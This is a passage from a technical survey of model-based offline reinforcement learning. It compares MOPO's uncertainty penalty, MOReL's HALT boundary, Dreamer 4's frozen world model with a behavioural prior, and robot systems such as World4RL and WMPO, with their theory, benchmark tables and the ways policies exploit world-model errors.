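u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖,

where Σᵢ is the spread predicted by network i and the bars denote its overall size. Training fits this spread to the noise around recorded transitions, and nothing in the training forces it to be large where there are no recordings. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristic has no theoretical guarantee and justify it by its results.

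Yu and colleagues also tune λ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem's λ would be 99 per unit of total variation distance. In the benchmark runs λ ranges from 0.5 to 5, but it multiplies a standard deviation, so the two scales are not comparable. For most datasets they tried penalties of 1 and 5 with rollouts of one and five steps, and reported the combination with the best final performance. Choosing this way requires running policies in the real environment, much as Ha and Schmidhuber did to choose their temperature. In *COMBO* (2021), a follow-up by members of both the MOPO and MOReL teams, Yu, Kumar and colleagues object that such tuning defeats the main purpose of offline learning.

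### MOReL's boundary

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's prediction is within a total variation distance α of the true dynamics. Otherwise it is unknown, even if the prediction is accurate. Kidambi and colleagues call this test an unknown state-action detector.

MOReL then builds a pessimistic version of the Markov decision process. Known state-action pairs follow the learned dynamics and give the usual reward. Unknown pairs lead to HALT, an extra state that the agent cannot leave, where it receives a fixed low reward of −κ at every step. Any planning or reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy in this process.

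For the theory, all rewards lie between −R and R, and κ equals R, so HALT is as bad as anything in the real environment. Let Jₚ(π) be the return in the pessimistic process. Let H, the hitting time, be the number of steps before π first reaches an unknown pair when it runs in the real environment. If the distribution of starting states is known, Theorem 1 of the MOReL paper reads

Jₚ(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

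Jₚ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2γRα/(1 − γ)² − 2R/(1 − γ) · E[γᴴ].

The proof compares runs of the same policy in both processes. While the policy stays within known pairs, the two runs separate with probability at most α per step, which gives the terms with α. Once the policy reaches an unknown pair, the pessimistic process gives a reward of −R at every step from then on, while the real environment might give as much as R. This difference produces the last term, which is discounted more the later the policy reaches an unknown pair.

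The hitting time appears only in the second inequality. Reaching an unknown state-action pair can make a policy look worse than it is but never better, so exploiting model errors there can't raise its estimated return. The later the policy reaches such a pair, the smaller the possible underestimate. At γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100R, a policy that reaches an unknown pair after 100 steps can look up to 73R worse than it is, and one that reaches it after 500 steps can look up to 1.3R worse.

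At γ = 0.99, each α term is 19,800Rα, while returns can only range from −100R to 100R, so the bound is uninformative unless α is below about 1%. Total variation also ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the true next state. MuJoCo, the simulator in both papers' experiments, is deterministic, and in a deterministic environment with continuous states even a tiny error in the predicted position gives a distance of 1. Taken literally, the theorem therefore makes every state-action pair in those experiments unknown. It is better read as an argument for the design than as a performance guarantee for the trained robots.

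In practice, MOReL uses the disagreement among an ensemble of four networks that predict the next state. The disagreement at a state-action pair is the largest distance between any two predictions. Kidambi and colleagues measure it across the whole dataset and set the threshold at the mean plus some number of standard deviations. An imagined rollout that crosses the threshold ends with a reward well below the lowest in the data. They too tuned their settings with rollouts in the real environment.

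### A limit on every offline method

Theorem 1 implies that MOReL can fall well short of the best policy if that policy soon enters unknown territory. Kidambi and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. For any γ of at least 0.95 they construct an environment and a dataset for which every policy learned from the data falls short of the best policy π* by at least

R/(4(1 − γ)²) · ε/log(1/(1 − γ)),

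where ε, which has to be small, limits the discounted share of time that the best policy spends on unrecorded pairs.

Their environment is a chain of states with three actions in each, and the only reward is at the far end. The recordings show the right action in the first and last states. In the second state they show only a wrong action, which leads back to the first. There is no data for the states between the second and the last, so any learner has to guess there. At γ = 0.99 the chain has about 47 states, and a policy learned from the recordings can need 10,000 steps on average to reach the end, although only about the next 100 steps count.

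The loss in this example matches the upper bound for MOReL with unlimited data, apart from a logarithmic factor. So in the worst case, no other method using the same recordings could do much better than stopping at the boundary. Ordinary tasks are often easier than this chain, which is built so that a network can't predict transitions that nobody recorded. In a walking robot, for example, neighbouring states behave alike, so a network can predict many of the missing transitions.

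### Soft penalty or hard boundary

The two methods treat a brief risk differently. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step where it is, and a single uncertain step with u = 2 leads to a well-recorded area where the reward is 1.1 per step. With λ = 1.5, MOPO subtracts 3 from the reward for the crossing. At γ = 0.99, the extra 0.1 per step adds about 9.9 to the discounted return, so MOPO's policy crosses. MOReL with a threshold below 2 sends the agent to HALT at the crossing, so its policy stays where it is. Yu and colleagues say a potential benefit of the soft penalty is that the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

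However, a large enough error can outweigh a soft penalty. In the two-action example with λ = 1.5, A scores 0.85 and the penalty on B is 3, so the agent picks B again whenever the head predicts more than 3.85 for it. MOReL with a threshold of 1 rejects B whatever reward the head predicts. A hard boundary therefore suits cases where prediction errors may be very large and the detector is good at finding them. A strict boundary also makes training harder, because the reward drops abruptly at the edge. Kidambi and colleagues report slow or noisy optimisation in that case and advise loosening the threshold.

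### Where the reward comes from

MOPO's theory assumes that the reward function is known, but the working algorithm learns it together with the dynamics, as one more output of each network. To extend the theorem, Yu and colleagues treat the reward as an extra coordinate of the next state, so u has to bound the error in the reward as well as in the dynamics. The two-action example relies on this extension because its error is in the reward head.

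MOReL assumes a known reward, although Kidambi and colleagues note that an agent could learn it from data. In their experiments, they computed the reward from the robot's state, including the velocity of its centre of mass, so their results are evidence about learned dynamics but not about learned reward heads. The main experiments for both MOPO and MOReL also used physical quantities such as positions and velocities, so they did not test whether a reward head still predicts reward correctly from a learned latent state.

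Both bounds concern J, the total of whatever reward the environment or the labels define, which may not be the reward people wanted. Uncertainty penalties can protect against model exploitation and against a reward head that extrapolates badly from good labels, but not against bad labels, which look just as certain as good ones.

### Results on the benchmark

Both groups tested their methods on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for offline learning. Of the simulated robots, halfcheetah runs on two legs, hopper has one leg and walker2d walks on two. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Mixed" data, which the MOReL paper calls "medium-replay", contain everything an agent recorded while it was learning. "Medium-expert" data combine a fully trained policy with a weaker one. A score of 0 matches a random policy and a score of 100 matches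 an expert. Behaviour cloning, in the first column of scores, trains a policy to copy the recorded actions.

| Data and robot | Cloning | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, halfcheetah | 2.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| Random, hopper | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
| Random, walker2d | 9.8 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 37.3 |
| Medium, halfcheetah | 36.1 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| Medium, hopper | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
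| Medium, walker2d | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Mixed, halfcheetah | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| Mixed, hopper | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Mixed, walker2d | 11.3 | 22.2 | 39.0 | 49.8 |
| Medium-expert, halfcheetah | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Medium-expert, hopper | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Medium-expert, walker2d | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |
| Average | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

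MOPO beats MBPO on eleven of the twelve datasets. Without the penalty, a policy trained in the model does slightly worse on average than one trained to copy the behaviour in the data.

The exception is hopper with medium-expert data, where MOPO scores 23.7 and MBPO 56.0. The size of the gap is uncertain because MBPO's runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34.5. But by Theorem 4.4, MOPO should still have done about as well as its data. Half of that data comes from a fully trained policy, so it should average around 50 or more, and cloning it reaches 111.9. Either u was too low somewhere, λ was too small, or SAC failed to find the best penalised policy, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

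MOReL's average of 64.4 is far above MOPO's (Kidambi and colleagues give MOPO 36.6 because their table lists one of its scores a point lower). But MOReL also used a different policy optimiser, a known reward and, in its standard settings, imagined rollouts of several hundred steps, where MOPO used one or five, so the gap is not evidence that a hard boundary is better than a soft penalty. MOReL's advantage comes entirely from hopper and walker2d. MOPO scores higher on all four halfcheetah datasets, although the difference on medium data is negligible.

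### Tasks the data were not collected for

Yu and colleagues also built two tasks in which the policy has to go beyond the recorded data. They recorded a halfcheetah and a four-legged "ant" learning to run forward, then replaced the recorded rewards with ones that favoured jumping for the halfcheetah and running at a 30-degree angle for the ant.

| Task | Best recorded episode | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
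| Halfcheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant, running at 30° | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

These tasks provide the best experimental evidence for the penalty. MOPO exceeded the best recorded episode in both, which a policy that only copied the data could hardly do. When Yu and colleagues removed only the penalty from MOPO, the average return fell to 19 on the ant task and to −981 on the jumping task, with a standard deviation of 5,625 between runs. On the ordinary mixed halfcheetah data, removing the penalty made almost no difference (6,409 without it, 6,406 with it). The penalty thus mattered most where the policy had to go beyond the recordings, though researchers dispute why it works.

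They also tested other versions of u on the jumping task. Ensemble disagreement gave 3,577, and the model's true error, which the simulator can supply, gave 3,819. A perfect estimate of the error therefore did no better than the heuristic in this case.

On the ant task, MOPO's score fell as the target angle increased. At 45 degrees it averaged 2,571, below the best recorded episode but far above the recorded mean. At 60 degrees it averaged 841, close to the recorded mean of 847, with large differences between runs. At 90 degrees it scored −503. The recordings contained little useful movement in those directions, and penalising uncertainty cannot supply the missing data.

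### An unpenalised learner that improves and then collapses

Kidambi and colleagues also tested MOReL on their own datasets, each with a million steps from a partly trained policy. MOReL achieved much higher returns than the policies that collected the data. For example, the return rose from 1,202 to 3,642 for hopper and from 1,241 to 3,663 for ant.

Kidambi and colleagues then trained a policy in the learned model, using the same data but no pessimism. At first this policy also did well, often matching the best model-free methods. After a few hundred updates, its real return fell quickly on hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d, which they interpret as the policy over-exploiting the model. MOReL's real return rose almost steadily throughout. An offline engineer can't see the real return during training, and so can't tell when to stop the unpenalised learner at its peak.

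Another experiment on hopper varied the threshold, set as a multiple of the networks' largest disagreement on the dataset. The figures are average returns late in training.

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | Return in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No boundary | 3,656 | 2,810 |

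With the four strictest thresholds, the policy earns more in reality than in the model, as it should if the model's return is a lower bound, but with a threshold of 5 or no boundary it earns less. The best real return comes from a threshold equal to the largest disagreement in the data, which is a natural boundary for the known region. The strictest threshold gave the lowest real return in this experiment, below even that of having no boundary.

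As in Doom, imagined return is highest without protection, so it cannot be used to choose the threshold. Kidambi and colleagues recommend more pessimism when the return in the model is well above the real return, but applying that rule requires some real trials.

### Successors

Later methods mostly changed where the pessimism enters. COMBO leaves the reward alone and trains the value function to give lower values to imagined state-action pairs and higher values to recorded ones, so it needs no uncertainty estimate. It averaged 5,309 on the jumping task, compared with 4,017 for MOPO. MOBILE (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) penalises uncertainty again but measures it differently. Each network in the ensemble predicts a next state, the value function turns each prediction into an estimate of future reward, and the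 penalty is the disagreement among those estimates. This is closer to G in the telescoping lemma, because networks can disagree about the next state without disagreeing about its value. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a penalty with a new kind of dynamics model and reports better results on D4RL than MOPO, COMBO and MOBILE. But penalties are no longer clearly necessary for a high score. The penalty-free method that Ni and colleagues developed from their bandit agent performs about as well as the leading pessimistic methods over 33 datasets, though it still uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to cut an imagined rollout short.

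In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) used MOPO's formula to train a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal-D in a learned model, with ensemble disagreement as the penalty. They found that the gap between imagined and simulated reward closed as λ increased. A smaller gap makes the imagined return more trustworthy, but it does not necessarily mean the policy is better, since a very cautious policy can also have a small gap. For physical robots, they cite a 2025 paper by Chenhao Li, Andreas Krause and Marco Hutter, who reported that a policy trained offline with an uncertainty-aware model could outperform the policy that had collected the data. Zymla and colleagues had to rebuild the offline training because the released code covered only online training and came without the dataset.

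## Freeze a large model and keep the policy close to the data

MOPO needs several separately trained networks to estimate uncertainty. Doing the same for Dreamer 4 would mean training several two-billion-parameter world models, each on at least 256 of Google's TPU chips. Hafner and colleagues rely on an accurate world model and a policy that stays close to what people did in the recordings, without an uncertainty penalty.

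The telescoping lemma gives a reason to expect this to work. The gap between imagined and true return depends only on model errors at the states and actions the policy visits inside the model. A policy that plays much like the recorded players mostly visits situations that resemble the training data, where the errors should be small.

### Three phases of training

In the first phase, a 400-million-parameter tokenizer learns to compress video frames. A 1.6-billion-parameter dynamics model then learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. It generates each frame by starting with random noise and removing the noise in four steps. Each predicted frame becomes an input for the next prediction, so small errors could build up. Hafner and colleagues therefore train the model on noisy frames and add slight noise to past frames during rollouts, which makes it more robust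 to errors in its own output.

The second phase adds a policy head and a reward head, two small networks that take the dynamics model's internal state and a description of the current task as input. The policy head learns by behaviour cloning, and the reward head learns from the task labels. The video prediction loss stays on because the shared network could otherwise lose its ability to predict frames while it adapts to the new heads.

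In the third phase, they freeze the shared network and the reward head and add a value head. A frozen copy of the cloned policy head serves as a behavioural prior, a record of how the players tended to act. Reinforcement learning then updates only the policy and value heads. Each imagined rollout starts from a different recorded moment.

One reason to freeze the shared network is to save computation, since training all of it helps only slightly. If the network keeps training, it must continue to use the prior, dynamics and reward losses. The reward head and the prior both take the shared network's output as input, so a change in that output could change their predictions even if their own weights stay fixed.

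### Keeping the task out of the predicted future

The dynamics model is a transformer, a network that processes its input as a series of vectors called tokens and uses attention to pass information between them. In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues add agent tokens, which carry the task. Agent tokens can attend to the image and action tokens, but not the other way around.

In recordings labelled with the task of mining a diamond, a diamond often appears soon after the label. If attention ran both ways, the network could learn to predict the diamond from the task label alone, and a policy inside that model could earn reward while standing still, a problem Hafner and colleagues call causal confusion. With one-way attention, the task can affect the imagined future only through the policy's actions.

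The choice of training data could cause a similar problem. Half of the sequences in the second phase come from the whole dataset, and the other half all show a player completing a task. If players succeed in 10% of ordinary sequences, they succeed in 55% of the mixture. A dynamics model trained on the mixture would greatly overestimate how often players succeed, so Hafner and colleagues train the dynamics only on the ordinary half "to avoid optimistic generations". They train the reward head on the mixture, which could make it overestimate reward in doubtful cases.

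These measures remove two sources of false success, but the model can still infer a player's goal from earlier frames and actions. Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, may have done this when it added large structures soon after a person placed a few blocks.

### Learning from the sign of the advantage

The advantage of an action is the return that followed it minus the value head's estimate. Many algorithms change the policy more when the advantage is larger. Dreamer 4 uses only its sign. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the frozen copy of the cloned policy. Training minimises

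L = ½ · mean₋[ln π(a|s)] − ½ · mean₊[ln π(a|s)] + 0.3 · mean[KL(π ‖ π₀)],

where mean₋ is the average over imagined steps with a negative advantage and mean₊ the average over the rest. The first two terms make disappointing actions less likely and successful ones more likely. The last contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the cloned one:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)).

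The divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is large when the policy π often picks an action that the cloned policy π₀ almost never picks. Hafner and colleagues chose this direction to keep the policy's behaviour reasonable. The opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), would mainly penalise the policy for no longer taking actions that the players took.

The two-action example, in which A is worth 1 and the reward head predicts 3 for a worthless B, shows how much these terms protect the policy. Suppose half of all imagined steps in a training batch have a positive advantage. In this state, B always has a positive advantage and A a negative one. The first two terms then push up the log-odds of B with a relative strength of 2, while the KL term pulls them back with a relative strength of 0.3 times the increase so far. The two balance when the log-odds have risen by 2/0.3, or about 6.7, which multiplies the odds of B by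 about 786.

| Probability of B in the cloned policy | Probability of B after training | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 0.11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 0.56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 0.93 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

At a weight of 0.3, the prior strongly protects only against actions the players almost never took. If they chose B one time in a hundred, the policy still learns to choose it most of the time.

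Using only the sign prevents a very large error from overwhelming the prior. Suppose the reward head predicted 10 for B instead of 3. An ordinary objective, predicted reward minus 0.3 times the KL divergence, would multiply the odds of B by about 10 trillion. Dreamer 4's objective would still multiply them by 786. But a tiny overestimate that changes the sign counts as much as a huge one. Hafner and colleagues chose the sign to give tasks with different reward scales equal attention, so the protection against exploitation is a side effect.

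### Where a behavioural prior falls short

The KL term limits how much the policy exploits errors in the dynamics and the reward head, without needing an estimate of those errors. But it measures only how unusual an action is, so it doesn't penalize a familiar action whose outcome the model predicts wrongly, and it penalizes unusual actions whether or not they would work well.

The term also applies one step at a time, so a policy can depart slightly from recorded behaviour at each of several hundred steps and end up in a state the players never reached. The cloned policy was not trained on data from such states either, so its probabilities there are guesses, and staying close to them gives little protection.

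*Dream to Remember* (2026) describes an even tighter restriction for robots. A frozen, pretrained policy turns noise into actions, and reinforcement learning only chooses the noise, so every action comes from the pretrained policy. Even so, training in imagination can exploit the world model's prediction errors.

In *DiWA*, Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025) froze a world model trained on about six hours of robot play and refined cloned policies inside it. They warn that reinforcement learning can exploit subtle model errors, so they add a behavioural prior that rewards the policy for actions that are likely under the cloned policy.

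### Results in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games of Minecraft that started in random worlds with an empty inventory. The goal was to get a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item.

| Item | Dreamer 4 | Cloning from the world model | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from scratch | VPT |
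|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
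| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that learned to copy players from 270,000 hours of web video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. Gemma 3 is a pretrained model for images and text. The most informative comparison is between the first two columns, because "cloning from the world model" is Dreamer 4 just before the third phase.

Training in imagination raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%, far more than chance variation between games would explain. In successful games, the agent also made the pickaxe faster, after 13.3 minutes on average compared with 17.0 before. It found diamonds in seven games, while the cloned policy found none. If the two were equally good at finding diamonds, Dreamer 4 would have all seven successes less than 1% of the time. The scores for the earliest items fell slightly, but chance could explain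 the drop.

This is good evidence that a policy can improve inside a frozen model without an uncertainty penalty. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the model, it should have done worse than the cloned policy in the real game. Some exploitation may still have occurred, but Hafner and colleagues give no success rates inside the model, so the gap between imagined and true return is unknown.

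Imagination training explains only part of the agent's success. Cloning from the world model instead of from scratch had already raised the pickaxe rate from 0.6% to 16.9%, a larger gain than reinforcement learning added. The agent also follows a fixed script of subtasks, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. A cloned policy that started from the world model but had no task input made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of games. VPT had no such input either, so it differs from Dreamer 4 in more than the amount of data. Because the script gives the policy one short goal at a time, errors probably build up less than they would with a single reward for diamonds.

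### How accurate the Minecraft model is

To test the world model directly, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis and none in another model, Lucid. Reinforcement learning can still find errors that a person doing these tasks would never come across, because it tries many action sequences and repeats whichever ones score well.

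Hafner and colleagues describe the model as far from a full copy of the game. It retains only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a place the player left ten seconds ago may look different on return. Inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time, which matters because the diamond task is mostly collecting and crafting items. If an imagined stone turned into iron, the reward head could correctly detect an iron item that the player never earned. Hafner and colleagues do not report a policy exploiting such an error.

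Hafner and colleagues also tested how well the model predicts the effects of actions in places where it had no action labels. They trained it on labelled video from the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and unlabelled video from two very different regions, the Nether and the End. On one measure of image accuracy, the model still gained 76% of the improvement that a full set of action labels would have brought in those regions. It did poorly there when trained only on Overworld video, so it still needed video from those regions.

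### World4RL: a frozen video model for robots

Several groups have used the same approach for robot arms. *World4RL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) freezes a 330-million-parameter diffusion model, which generates each camera image by gradually removing noise. A separate classifier labels the imagined image as a task success or failure. World4RL then improves a cloned policy inside the frozen model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

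The policy outputs an average action and a spread around it. PPO implementations commonly allow a spread of up to e², or about 7.4, but Jiang and colleagues lower the limit to 1. This keeps the sampled actions closer to those in the training data. It restricts the policy less than Dreamer 4's prior does, because the average action can still drift away from the demonstrations over many updates.

They also trained the world model on more varied data. In simulation, it learned each task from 50 expert demonstrations, 150 attempts by the cloned policy and 30 sequences of random actions. Removing either the random sequences or the limit on spread clearly reduced performance on the two tasks they tested. Without the limit, results also varied more during training. An accurate pretrained model was therefore not enough by itself for the best results.

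On six simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 51.5% for the cloned policy to 67.5%. On six tasks with a real Franka arm, it rose from 68.3% to 93.3%, with 20 trials per task. A diffusion policy, a stronger kind of cloned policy that used no world model, reached 88.3%. The difference is six successes in 120 trials, which could be due to chance. Every trial of a task began from the same scene and robot position, so the results provide little evidence of how well the policy handles new arrangements.

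*Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and Shen, 2026) reports a similar gain for a wheeled robot whose policy was trained with a KL term like Dreamer 4's. The policy succeeded 66.7% of the time in six real settings, compared with 33.3% for cloning. The policies also differed in design, so the gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone.

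### WMPO: fit the model to the policy first

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *WMPO*, drop the KL term so that the policy can explore new behaviour. Leaving it out also saves memory. They collect data from the policy before training it, rather than holding it near old data. They first pretrain a video model on a large collection of robot recordings, most of which show successes. They then run the cloned policy on the real task and use its attempts, including the failures, to fine-tune the video model and train a success classifier. They found that without this step, the model simulated failures poorly.

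The policy then trains in the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs eight imagined attempts from the same start and makes the actions in attempts that score above the group's average more likely. A limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too fast, but nothing keeps it close to the demonstrations.

On four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 real attempts, and to 57.6% with 1,280. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of successful and failed attempts without a world model, reached 37.3% and 42.4% with the same data. The policy also learned a recovery that was not in the demonstrations. When a square block hit the stick it was meant to slide onto, the policy lifted the block, realigned it and tried again, whereas the cloned policy kept pushing. A strong behavioural prior might have discouraged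 this recovery.

The evidence from a real robot is weaker. On the same insertion task, with a clearance of 5 millimetres, the cloned policy succeeded in 53% of 30 trials, DPO in 60% and WMPO in 70%. The difference between 53% and 70% is five trials, which could easily be due to chance.

### Imagined successes that fail on the robot

In these robot systems the reward depends only on whether the classifier detects success, so the most dangerous error is for the world model to predict success from actions that would fail in reality. In one of Jiang and colleagues' simulated tasks, the arm fails to pull a coffee cup. Given the same actions, their model predicts the failure, while three other world models generate a success. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) reports that another video model, Ctrl-World, often shows a task succeeding when the real robot fails from the same starting image.

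WMPO's model makes this mistake too. In one example, its prediction is accurate until the final frame, where it fails to show the block getting stuck. Zhu and colleagues say such cases are relatively rare in their validation data. They also report an F1 score above 0.95 for their success classifier (1 would mean no missed successes and no false alarms) and conclude that the classifier effectively mitigates reward hacking.

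A good classifier cannot catch the error with the stuck block, because the imagined video does show a completed task. The mistake is in the predicted dynamics. If the policy learns to produce such endings, it is exploiting the model. The classifier can also be wrong about the video itself. With an F1 score of 0.95, about one in twenty predicted successes could be false, and policy training can make these false successes more common.

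GRPO can make a rare false success especially influential. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of seven successes gets 0.38. A false success from a hard starting position therefore counts seven times as much as a true success from an easy one. If all eight attempts had been correctly scored as failures, the algorithm would have discarded the group.

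Later systems add further protection. *HaWMPO* (2026) restores a KL term and adds a model meant to detect hallucinated video, while *WoVR* (2026) periodically updates the world model to match the changing policy. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one of its learned predictors, which estimates task progress, to choose starting points for rollouts but not as a reward. The predictor learned only from expert demonstrations and is unreliable outside them, so a policy could raise the estimate without making real progress.

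### Separating the effect of freezing

Dreamer 4, World4RL and WMPO each combine a frozen model with several other choices, so their success does not show what freezing contributes. The closest evidence is Dreamer 4's comparison with a fully trained network, which suggests that freezing the weights does little harm when there is no new data. But Hafner and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and they report no run without the behavioural prior.

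The most direct test of freezing is in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026). They trained five agents that normally keep updating their world models, and stopped the updates at different points. After that, the policies kept learning and the agents kept playing the real game. The table gives final Pong scores, which range from −21 to 21. Times are fractions of the normal training period, and all runs lasted 1.5 times that long.

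| Model frozen at | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| 0.5 | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| 0.75 | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| 1.0 | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

Freezing the model ruined DreamerV3, hurt DIAMOND and TWISTER, and did not hurt Simulus. It hurt STORM only when done early. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The frozen models also got neither the new data nor the extra training, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. *Rollback* (2026) does not separate them either. Its robot extracted 1.90 blocks in a row with a frozen model and 2.60 with an updated one.

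Lu and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch inside the finished, frozen models. All five did far worse in the real game than the original agents; DIAMOND's score fell from 19.7 to −9.6. These policies started with no knowledge of the game and had no prior to keep them close to recorded play, whereas Dreamer 4 started with a policy that could already make a stone pickaxe in 89% of games. That difference may explain why only Dreamer 4 succeeded, but its world model is also at least seven times as large and learned from far more data. Training Dreamer 4's policy from scratch in the same frozen model, without the KL term, would help separate these explanations.

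## Keep the model and reward head learning

The argument against freezing and the argument for staying close to the data both start from the telescoping lemma. Policy training changes which states and actions the policy visits, so a model that was accurate for the behaviour policy may be wrong for the new one, and more training against the frozen model will not reveal the error. A behavioural prior reduces this problem but also limits how much the policy can improve.

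Some researchers keep updating the model and reward head while they train the policy. Most collect new data from the real environment. Others work offline and change the model so that the policy gains less from the model's errors.

### The refitting loop in Dreamer 3

Dreamer 3, also written DreamerV3, trains its world model, value function and policy together while it plays. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* describes the loop:

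1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the program stores what happened in a buffer of up to 5 million steps.
2. The program assembles a training batch of 16 sequences of 64 steps each. It takes the newest sequences first and fills the rest of the batch with random older ones.
3. The dynamics model and reward head learn to fit the batch.
4. The policy and value function learn from imagined rollouts that start from states in the batch.

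In Minecraft, the program makes one such update for every 32 steps of play, or about 3 million updates in a run of 100 million steps.

As the first section explained, such a loop corrects overestimates because the policy seeks them out and so collects data that disprove them. It does not correct underestimates in this way. In the two-action example, if B were worth 3 and the head predicted 0, the policy would avoid B and might never collect the label that proves the head wrong. Dreamer 3 gives the policy a small bonus for varying its actions, which makes finding underestimates more likely but does not guarantee it.

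As in the earlier Dreamers, the policy's objective does not update the world model. But an ablation in the paper implies that gradients from value prediction help shape the model's latent state, though performance depends mostly on the loss for reconstructing the agent's observations. The value function also learns partly from real rewards in the buffer, which gives it some protection against a faulty reward head.

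The drawback of this loop is that the agent must make its mistakes in the real environment. The Minecraft run amounts to about 1,400 hours of play. Physical robots need to learn from much less experience, and *DayDreamer* (2022) reports that Dreamer could learn online on four real robots without a simulator. One of them, a wheeled robot, learned to drive to a goal using only camera images.

### Learning from another agent's data

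A comparison of Dreamer 3 agents on 31 simulated control tasks and simple games helps show how much an agent's own data matter. An "active" agent collected its own data. A "passive" agent trained on everything the active agent had recorded, and a "tandem" agent received the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. The passive and tandem agents kept updating their world models throughout and lacked only data from their own behaviour.

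Both often did worse than the active agent, and their world models made larger errors when they ran in the real environment. The active agent had corrected its model in the states its own policy visited. The other agents' policies developed differently and drifted into states that the active agent had rarely recorded. The model's predictions were worse in those states, so the policy chose worse actions, which led to more unfamiliar states. Continued training on old data did not prevent this.

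The researchers also gave new policies the active agent's finished world model and kept it frozen. Performance still suffered, by amounts that varied by task. This agrees with the Pong experiment in the previous section, where new policies did badly inside the finished models of successful agents. A model can be accurate enough for the policy it was trained with but too inaccurate for a new one.

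The passive agent generally matched the active agent's performance when 10% of its data came from its own policy. The researchers then tried collecting data only when necessary. Every 5,000 steps, they ran four test episodes and divided the world model's loss on them by its loss on the recorded data. If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected 2,000 more steps. This needed only 5.67% more data on average, not counting the test episodes, which also ran in the real environment.

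Passive agents did even worse with only expert data, because experts visit a narrow range of states. They did better with data recorded by an agent that had explored states where an ensemble of models disagreed. But on harder tasks, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant behaviour, and a mixture of exploration and task reward worked better. Broad data collected before training can therefore replace some of the correction that the loop provides.

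### World-VLA-Loop: refit the model between rounds

Large video models take too much compute to update every few steps. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) refit theirs between rounds of policy training instead. Their policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

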